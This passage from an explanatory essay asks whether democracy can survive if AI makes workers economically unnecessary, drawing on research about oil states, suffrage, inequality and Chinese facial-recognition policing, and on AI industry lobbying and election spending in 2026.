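Nearly all the rich democracies in this record also needed large, educated workforces, so it can't show whether wealth protects democracy once that need has gone. The record also stops in 2007. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research organisation that rates political systems, classified Hungary as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections without meeting democratic standards. Hungary was well above Boix's income threshold, and its government had weakened the courts and the press without a coup.

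Re-equilibration also requires that the shock not be too sudden and that politicians still answer to the public. Boix adds that employers may become less willing to support public spending on health and education. In the twentieth century many businesses could support it because it gave them better workers. A company that hires only a small part of the labour force gets little from such spending and may resist paying for it. Voters without good jobs may stop asking for training and demand money instead, which makes compromise harder.

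How much leverage people lose depends on how far automation goes. In 2021 Boix thought the most likely outcome was "quasi-automation", in which AI replaces everyone except the highly skilled. Skilled workers would keep their bargaining power and might side with the owners. AI has since become very good at some of the specialist work that seemed safest from automation, including programming, so being highly skilled seems to offer less protection than it did.

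Progress could also stop before AI replaces most people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. If AI kept making mistakes that only people could catch, the people who caught them could still strike. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose work Carvalho discusses, expected AI to lower many people's wages without causing mass joblessness, which would mean that employers still needed workers.

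### Owners who need customers

*Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine the objection that nobody will buy the products if nobody earns a wage. In the model, owners control all policy, and everyone buys goods in the same order, from necessities up to luxuries, until their money runs out. When AI replaces all the skilled workers, the middle class disappears and the makers of luxuries lose their customers.

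These owners have a selfish reason to support a universal basic income, which pays everybody the same amount. In the model, a tax on all owners' profits at rate *t* pays for it. Each worker can then buy this many goods:

> Goods per worker = wage ÷ (price × (1 − *t*) + production cost × *t*)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that unskilled work pays 10 and every good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make. Without a tax, each worker buys the first ten goods, and the owner of each of those goods makes a profit of 0.5 per worker. A 50% tax on profits raises the number of goods each worker buys to 13.3. The owner of the thirteenth good then makes 0.25 per worker after tax instead of nothing, while the owner of the fifth makes 0.25 instead of 0.5, because workers already bought that good without the tax.

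If the owner of the thirteenth good decides policy, workers get a basic income. But Saint-Paul shows that if owners compete by paying politicians, the policy with the highest total profits wins. In the example, total profits are 5 per worker without the tax and 3.3 with it, so the makers of necessities can outbid the makers of luxuries, and redistribution falls to zero.

Owners could instead restrict AI, so that skilled workers keep their salaries and go on buying luxuries. A single owner in charge of policy would usually prefer AI with a basic income, unless the state could not collect enough tax to fund the basic income. Competing lobbyists would keep the restrictions only if they expected heavy taxes after lifting them.

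Owners' need for customers therefore protects the public only if the right owners are in charge. Saint-Paul deliberately leaves out voters, who would favour redistribution whatever the owners wanted, which makes the model's politics bleaker than those of a working democracy. But the model may be too optimistic in assuming that all owners sell to the public, since a real AI company could sell mainly to other companies. A basic income would not restore anyone's leverage. In the example, the owner of the thirteenth good would set the income just high enough for people to buy that good.

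### Rights without leverage

Pensioners can't go on strike, and few could fight in a war, but they are among the best-protected groups in many democracies. They vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. This suggests that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs.

Pensioners, however, have allies among younger workers, who have parents to worry about, expect to retire one day, and can still strike. If nearly everyone were in a pensioner's position, few such allies would be left. The example of pensioners shows that a democracy can protect a large group that lacks economic leverage, but it is weaker evidence that a democracy could survive if almost nobody had any.

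A government obeys its courts partly because officials would refuse to carry out an illegal order, whether from conviction or from fear of prison. This protection doesn't depend directly on voters' economic value, so it could outlast the need for workers as long as people staffed the important offices. If AI systems did the officials' work, this protection would depend on whether those systems obeyed the law or whoever gave them instructions. A system that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than an official who fears prison, but one that always obeyed the president would be much worse.

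Carvalho doubts that moral commitment would be enough. He expects the rich to live increasingly apart from everyone else and to lose the shared identity that makes them care about them. This could happen, but people also defend the rights of foreigners and severely disabled people from whom they expect nothing in return. Neither side has good evidence about whether these attitudes would last for several generations if people no longer depended on each other.

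Votes can also give people new leverage. AI companies need land, electricity and building permits, which elected governments can refuse. Carvalho expects governments to remove these obstacles because they want growth and fear losing to China. But a town that votes against a data centre can make a company bargain, even if no residents work there.

### How much do employers still need people?

AI had not replaced most human work by the end of 2026, but workers in the United States received an unusually small share of income. Pay and benefits were 52.7% of business output outside farming in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). On a measure that covers the whole economy, the share was 49.6%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026)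 reports that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

The decline began long before today's AI. By another measure, which Boix cites, the American share fell from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58% from the mid-1980s onwards. He also cites a study of 59 countries that found an average fall of five percentage points between 1975 and 2013. AI may be adding to an old trend, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

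Labour's share of income is also a poor measure of workers' leverage, because workers who receive half of the income may still be needed for nearly all of the production. Output per hour is a better clue, because it should rise very quickly if machines are replacing people on a large scale. It grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, barely more than its average of 2.2% since 1947. Growth was much faster in the third quarter alone, when output rose at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked stayed the same, but quarterly figures vary a lot.

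Layoffs are the most visible sign of AI replacing workers. American employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI from January to November 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese report on figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That is 21% of all cuts announced in those months and 160% more than in the same months of 2025, but it equals only about 0.1% of the roughly 160 million people working in the United States.

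The wider job market was fairly healthy. Announced job cuts of all kinds were 41% lower than a year earlier, and hiring plans were 36% higher (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Unemployment was 4.1% in October (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

The count of AI layoffs could be wrong in either direction. Employers choose which reason to give, and "we are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "sales are falling". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data did not support the employers' explanations. But a firm that stops recruiting trainees doesn't have to announce any job cuts, so the count misses some of the work that AI takes over. CFi.CN mentions research that found early-career employees were more affected than others.

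AI layoffs are also spreading beyond technology companies. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, more than sixteen times as many as in October, and many of them were insurers or makers of consumer goods. Procter & Gamble plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. It sells soap and nappies, which people buy even when short of money, so it resembles the makers of necessities in Saint-Paul's model, which don't need a large middle class. However, one company's plan is only weak evidence for the model.

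Union membership was low well before AI could do much office work. Just after the Second World War, about a third of American workers belonged to a union, as did over two-thirds of workers in some small European countries. By 2021, according to Boix, membership had fallen to around 10% in the United States and France, less than a fifth in Germany and about a quarter in the United Kingdom. Collective agreements still cover nearly all French employees, including the large majority who don't belong to a union. But most American workers have no union to negotiate for them, so they would face rapid automation without an organisation that could call a strike while employers still needed them.

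## What does history show about rulers who need their people less?

No country has run without most of its people's work, so researchers can test the leverage theory only on partial cases. If the theory is right, rulers who depend less on their people for money and force should share less power. The best-studied rulers of this kind govern oil states, where a small workforce can produce most of the government's income.

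### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and tested whether a country's fuel exports predicted its score five years later. He controlled for the country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, its OECD membership and the year.

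For every percentage point of GDP that came from fuel exports, the later score was about 0.035 points lower. In Nigeria or Kuwait, where fuel exports were around 45% of GDP, that adds up to about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. The leverage theory would predict this difference, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private producers, while an oil field employs few people and pays the state.

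Ross also tested possible reasons for oil's effect on democracy. Countries that relied more on ordinary personal and business taxes were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 17%. Government spending accounted for about 7% of the effect and military spending for 6%. Most of the effect remained unexplained. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have a larger share of their workers in the military.

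Comparing countries can mislead because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Researchers can remove lasting differences with country fixed effects, which essentially compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross mentions in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this method in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), with data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil prevents democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that at most eight might have suffered politically.

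Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They point out that no country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and that only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and the money began to reach the rulers.

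The political effect of oil seems to have begun soon afterwards. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The gap is fivefold if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. The effect also holds when each country is compared with its own past (country fixed effects). Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo had found, but Andersen and Ross show that other countries democratized much more in the same years.

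Ross was defending his own earlier finding, and researchers who split their data at a convenient date can find a pattern that isn't real. But the nationalisations are a good independent reason to expect a change around then, and the result is the same for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990. If the result is right, oil in the ground made little difference to politics until rulers controlled the income from it.

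Oil's effect on democracy is hard to separate from the effect of region, partly because democracy spread quickly after 1980 in Latin America, Eastern Europe and Africa but not in the Middle East, where many of the oil states are. Smith and Waldner (2021) argue that particular events in the Middle East and North Africa have been mistaken for a worldwide effect of oil. Indonesia and Mexico, both major oil producers, became democracies at the end of the twentieth century.

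Oil may also have determined which countries exist. In another article, summarised by University of Virginia staff, Waldner and Smith argue that studies of the Arabian Peninsula suffer from survivorship bias. If oil helped small monarchies there stay independent while larger neighbours absorbed similar monarchies without oil, today's list of countries would include the oil-rich monarchies but not the oil-poor ones needed for a fair comparison. Oil would appear to have made these countries autocratic when it had actually helped existing autocracies survive as independent states. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* examines a similar possibility in Brunei, starting with oil exploration under colonial rule.

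Researchers still disagree about oil's average effect on democracy. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and freedom. In a review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) concludes that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Even if Ross is right, this would not show that oil destroys democracies.

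### Why Norway stayed democratic

Norway is the usual counterexample. It had universal suffrage by 1913 and began producing oil only in 1971. The government still taxes wages and spending heavily. It puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and a budget rule limits withdrawals to an average of about 3% of the fund a year. When the oil money arrived, voters, parties and courts were already strong enough to influence these decisions.

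Ross's estimates also suggest that oil does less harm to democracy in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points. With an average income of $8,000, the same discovery would lower the score by only 0.16 points. Some of this difference arises because $10 billion is a smaller share of a richer economy.

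*Oil discoveries and democracy*, by Masi and Ricciuti, reports that a growing number of papers argue that natural resources can help or harm a country depending on the quality of its institutions. Guyana, a much poorer democracy than Norway, began producing oil in late 2019. *Ballots over Barrels*, by Swenson and Schmoll, finds that oil has not fundamentally changed Guyana's politics, though only a few years have passed.

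However, Norway is only a partial test of the leverage theory. Oil made its government less dependent on taxpayers, but Norwegian employers still needed workers and the army still needed recruits. Norway's experience is good evidence that a democracy can survive a large oil income, but it leaves open whether the same institutions would survive if Norwegians' labor also lost its economic value.

### Workers, riots and the vote

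If people gain political power by being useful, democracy should have spread as rulers came to need more from them. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023) traces the expansion of voting rights to changes in the work industry required. Early factories split skilled crafts into simple tasks that almost anyone could do. In American manufacturing, the skilled share of the workforce fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. In Britain, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845. Elites refused poor people the vote because they expected them to use it to take elites' property.

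Electricity and the assembly line then increased the demand for people who could read instructions and repair machines. Wages rose and incomes became more equal, so owners had less to fear from majority rule. In this account, factory owners had always needed workers, but workers had little leverage while each one was easy to replace.

The dates only partly fit the idea that rulers share power when they need people's work. By 1914, about a fifth of independent countries had competitive elections in which all men could vote. Just after the First World War, 42% did (28 countries), although the assembly line had barely reached most of Europe. By 1940, democratic breakdowns and war had reduced the number to 13, even though industry needed skilled workers more than before. Workers' economic usefulness clearly did not protect democracy on its own.

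Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig tested the role of workers more directly in *Who Revolts?* (2019). They recorded which social groups dominated about 200 mass campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006. Campaigns dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle class were more likely than other campaigns to bring democracy, especially in urbanised countries, and the pattern was clearest for industrial workers. Industrial workers can stop production, and their unions already organise them. But they may be more willing to join when a government is already weak, which would make their campaigns look more effective than they were.

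People can frighten a government without being economically useful to it. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied European countries from 1820 to 1938 and found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. They used these events to measure how threatened each government felt. The measure is useful because a country's own voting reforms are unlikely to have caused a neighbour's revolt, although an economic crisis could affect both countries at once.

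A study of England comes closer to the situation people fear from AI. In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, and Parliament passed the Great Reform Act the next year.

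So workers who were being replaced by machines influenced politics by making property owners afraid of worse violence, but they gained little from it themselves. The Act mainly gave the vote to better-off townspeople and left nearly all labourers without it, while the courts transported hundreds of rioters to Australia. A government that could easily prevent riots would have had even less reason to make concessions.

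### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Governments also need their people to fight wars. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, covers taxes in 20 countries over two centuries. It found that governments sharply raised taxes on top incomes and inheritances when they mobilised mass armies, above all in the First World War, and that countries that stayed out of the war raised them much less. The top rate of income tax in the United States rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Extending the vote did not consistently lead to such increases.

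Scheve and Stasavage explain this mainly by fairness. When the state was conscripting poor men to fight, people thought the rich should sacrifice something too, particularly if they were making money from the war. This differs a little from leverage, since soldiers did not have to threaten to stop fighting. But in both cases the claim on the rich depends on ordinary people doing something the state needs. Scheve and Stasavage don't expect war to bring such taxes back, because modern weapons have made mass armies less useful. Automated weapons would continue that trend.

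The case that war led to the vote itself is weaker. Sweden and the Netherlands stayed neutral in the First World War and still adopted universal suffrage between 1917 and 1921. Their governments had no mass army to reward, but they had watched revolutions break out in Russia and Germany.

### Inequality and elected strongmen

AI could also make incomes more unequal long before it replaces most workers. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, examined whether income inequality endangers elected governments, using data on 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. They identified 23 periods of democratic erosion, in which an elected leader weakened both the checks from courts or parliament and those from voters, the press or civil society. Most of their tests measure inequality by the Gini coefficient of income after taxes and benefits, which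 runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has it all.

Each extra point on this scale raised the odds of erosion by about 7%. The predicted risk in any given year was 4% for Sweden, which scored 26.4, and 8.4% for the United States, which scored 38.4. For South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data, it was 31%. These figures are the chance that a country is in a period of erosion that year. The chance that a new period begins is much smaller, because the periods lasted nine years on average.

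Rau and Stokes obtained similar results in more than 100 versions of the analysis, including one with country fixed effects. In that version, the same country was more likely to experience erosion when its incomes were more unequal, which makes it harder to attribute the result to permanent features of unequal countries. Wealth held by the richest 1% predicted erosion slightly better than other measures of inequality did. But a financial crisis or the decline of an industry could make incomes more unequal and also make voters angry for other reasons, and country fixed effects would not control for such events.

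Ansell and Samuels (2018) dispute that inequality lowers the quality of democracy, finding no clear evidence for it across countries. Inequality fell in Brazil in the 2000s without any improvement in its democracy, and Turkey's democracy declined with no apparent change in inequality. Part of the disagreement may be about whether to measure gradual changes in the quality of democracy or periods in which an elected leader dismantles checks on his own power.

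Even if inequality does erode democracy, it seems to do so through voters' resentment rather than because owners no longer need the majority. Rau and Stokes think resentful voters lose faith in courts and parliaments, then elect a leader who promises to override these institutions. Some of these leaders even made incomes more equal, as Evo Morales did in Bolivia. People could therefore lose democracy while owners still needed them as much as before.

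The study also makes Norway's example less reassuring for established democracies. Age protects a democracy from coups, but Rau and Stokes found no sign that it protects against erosion by an elected leader.

### Facial recognition in China

The closest evidence on AI itself comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studied facial recognition in Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below the province. It combined news data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest, which is large for this data, led local police and other security agencies to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next three months.

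It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues used thunder, rain and other weather conditions, which affect whether people gather in the street and which no official controls. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, weather that favours unrest should produce less unrest in places where the police already have a lot of AI.

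An additional standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half when police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras without AI had no effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run or more modern local governments.

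The police also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence for one part of the leverage theory, that AI can reduce the number of people a government needs to control the rest. The police didn't need anything close to a frontier model, so a government can buy this kind of control without owning much compute.

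The evidence is limited because the purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, and the main result is only weakly significant in the simplest version of the test. The unrest data come from news reports in a country with censorship, although Beraja and colleagues found similar levels in figures from Radio Free Asia. They also say they do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI. China was a dictatorship long before its police had facial recognition. The study also did not measure whether local governments made fewer concessions once protest became rarer.

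### How far the comparison with oil goes

Oil and AI could both give a government a large income that needs few workers, but AI income would be harder to collect. An oil field can't move, so a government can tax it heavily or seize it, whereas AI companies can shift their profits abroad. A government could seize a data centre, but the chips would soon lose much of their value, and the government might not be able to import new ones.

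Private companies now receive most of the income from AI. If Andersen and Ross are right, that matters a great deal, because oil seems to have had little effect on democracy as long as companies kept the profits. A government would resemble an oil state if it got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies or owned them itself. The studies of oil contain much less evidence about companies that become powerful enough to influence the government.

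In another way, the comparison with oil is too mild, because oil money can pay soldiers and police but cannot replace them. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military. In late 1978 the oil workers went on strike, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. A ruler with automated oil fields and automated forces would not have depended on the workers or the soldiers.

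Finally, most oil states were never secure democracies. Nearly all governments in the Middle East have been authoritarian since independence, so oil helped their rulers keep power from a public that had never had it. Taking the vote from people who are used to it is probably harder, because they already have parties, courts and newspapers to defend it.

Venezuela is one of the few countries where a public used to voting lost its democracy while the state depended on oil revenue. Smith and Waldner note that oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy there. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, then had the constitution rewritten to give the president much greater powers, and Rau and Stokes classify the country as an autocracy by the end of their data. But Venezuela had depended on oil throughout its democratic decades, so oil alone cannot explain why its democracy failed when it did.

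## Does AI money already buy political influence?

Unlike a ruler with oil money, the companies and investors that earn most of the income from AI can turn it into political power only by influencing people in government. Political scientists have argued for decades about how much influence money buys.

### Whose wishes does policy follow?

The most cited evidence is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). It covers 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource. For each issue, Gilens and Page used a national poll to estimate support at different income levels and checked whether the federal government made the proposed change within four years. Changes supported by one in five affluent Americans happened 18% of the time, compared with 45% for changes supported by four in five. Support among middle-income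 Americans made almost no difference after Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and the main interest groups.

Rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same things, which complicates some journalists' conclusion that the United States was an oligarchy. Winship points out in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes* that the correlation between the two groups' preferences is 0.78. A correlation of 1 would mean that their support always rose and fell together.

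*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, re-examines the same issues and counts how often the rich and the middle class disagreed. Majorities of both groups favoured 978 changes and opposed 616, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016), leaving only 185 on which they split. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. With so few cases, a difference this small could easily be chance.

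In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns explains how the original result could arise even if politicians ignored the rich. Suppose three proposals have the support of 30%, 50% and 70% of middle-income people, and 40%, 60% and 80% of the rich. The groups differ by ten points on each proposal but rank them in the same order, so a government that listened only to the middle class and adopted its favourite would also adopt the favourite of the rich. The same overlap makes it hard to prove that the middle class determines policy.

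The "affluent" in this research are people at the 90th percentile, who earned about $146,000 in 2012. Very few of them are billionaires. In a 2026 exchange on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?*, Enns argues that policy does respond to the general public, but both sides agree that we can learn nothing about the truly rich from the polls. Gilens and Page's result on interest groups is more relevant to AI companies. After accounting for public opinion, they found that organised groups, especially business groups, had an influence of their own.

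Studies outside the United States also find that policy tilts towards people with high incomes, though the size of the tilt varies. Wouter Schakel (2021) examined about 300 policy proposals in the Netherlands from 1979 to 2012 and found that policy followed the preferences of the well-off much more closely than anyone else's. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024), by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, compares dozens of countries and finds a small advantage for the rich. The middle class seems to do better on taxes and benefits, where its influence in rich democracies has held steady for decades even as market incomes grew less equal.

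Campaign donations can't easily explain the Dutch result, because private money plays a small part in Dutch elections. Something else must favour the well-off there, such as their higher turnout or the fact that most politicians are well-paid graduates themselves. Money may still matter a lot in the United States, but unequal results alone don't prove that money caused them.

### Who paid, and for what

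American companies have to disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, bringing their total since the start of 2024 to about $37 million.

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than AI labs do. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.5 million over the same period, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

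These are tiny sums for the companies. At the rate it expected for 2026, OpenAI spends $7.5 million on computing about every 80 minutes. The totals don't show whether influence is cheap or another million dollars of lobbying achieves very little. Some of the growth probably reflects more legislation to lobby on, since POGO cites a count of at least 99 bills about AI in the current Congress.

Much more money went into the November 2026 midterms, which decided control of Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups. Most of these groups were super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The Center campaigns for stricter rules on such donations.

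*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main national AI super PAC networks, Leading the Future and Public First. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) relays New York Times reporting on Meta's own committees.

| Network | Main funders | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws |
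| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million | Stronger safeguards |
| Meta's committees | Meta, $65 million, of which it later took back $25 million | AI-friendly candidates, particularly in states considering new rules |

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may not matter much, because a gift that pays for a group's research or publicity frees other money for campaigning.

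Public First spent money in support of AI regulation, so the head of one AI safety group was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, and it might also gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet. But neither network supported voters who wanted fewer data centres or no frontier models at all.

Disclosure has limits too. Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

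### How their candidates did

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent 42% of their money for all the primaries on this one candidate.

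Bores lost even though his side spent more. Leading the Future had defeated a prominent opponent, but it is hard to call the result a victory for the group because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the industry became more cautious. Sledge found that until late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent the most on such a race in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Stan puts the amount at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

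White's $250 million is mostly cryptocurrency money, so it is weak evidence about AI donors on their own. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Public First had one success in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a candidate who later lost the general election.

Dayen (2026) reports in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* that AI's biggest funders held back because their money might hurt the candidates who received it. Brockman reportedly cancelled a $25 million gift to Leading the Future. In October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

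Their opponents, meanwhile, campaigned against the industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races, compared with two such ads between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight opposes these companies and had a reason to make the issue look important, but political campaigns usually test messages before paying to broadcast them. In a California legislative race, a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting Jackie Elward's opponent. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reports that Elward made the money an issue and won.

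The money may have had some effect despite the losses. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats. In a year like that, many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. Nobody knows how Graham would have done without the extra $4 million or so.

Win rates are an equally poor measure of political influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

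Donors to a safe candidate may care more about getting a hearing afterwards than about changing the result. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get more access in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, randomly describing the attendees as either constituents or campaign donors. Senior officials were more than three times as likely to attend when they expected donors. The experiment measured only access, and a politician who meets a donor can still vote against the donor's wishes.

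Political spending may gain more influence through fear than through access. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to introduce an AI bill, which would give Leading the Future influence that doesn't appear in votes, advertisements or election results. But fear fades if the threat stops working. White thinks politicians have much less reason to be afraid after Ohio, where Fairshake and its allies spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate and he won anyway.

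### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The voluntary agreement, which Trump described as "morally binding", listed safeguards and called for the companies to police themselves. A few days later he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force had 120 days to report and was meant partly to prevent too much regulation (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

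The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the companies set them for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Control standards and reviews by the companies' boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

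Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing these deadlines. The companies also hire their own auditors, who have a reason to be lenient if they hope to keep the contract. Even so, outside auditors will learn things about frontier models that only the developers know now, and could make it harder for a company to deny a problem later.

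Neither Leading the Future nor Public First got everything it had paid to promote. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a national rulebook that would override state laws. The accord is light, but it is voluntary, so it cannot override any law. Public First wanted stronger safeguards, and the accord includes some but provides no means of enforcing them.

The companies clearly had access. Their leaders had lunch at the White House on the day of the signing. Meta had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and $5 million towards his new ballroom, and Google and Nvidia also contributed to the ballroom, according to Anastasakos. Few critics of the industry can get the president's attention this way.

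But the terms have other explanations. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, seven months before Leading the Future existed. Technology investors had already given to his campaign, though, so the timing doesn't entirely rule out their influence. Trump also wanted American companies to stay ahead of China. And in July 2023 Biden, who had different donors and was more willing to regulate, announced similar voluntary promises from seven AI companies, including outside testing. A president who wants quick results and has no new law from Congress will often settle for promises, regardless of who donated.

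### States, neighbours and staff

The industry has had less success against the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, a ban that large technology companies and investors wanted. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it after governors and attorneys general from both parties objected. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. Leading the Future was still campaigning for a single set of national rules at the midterms. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such campaign spending as blocking state rules and punishing the legislators behind them.

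The state laws do show some influence, however. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophes. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed a milder law that mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed Bores's bill in December 2025, but only after amendments brought it close to California's law and cut the fines.

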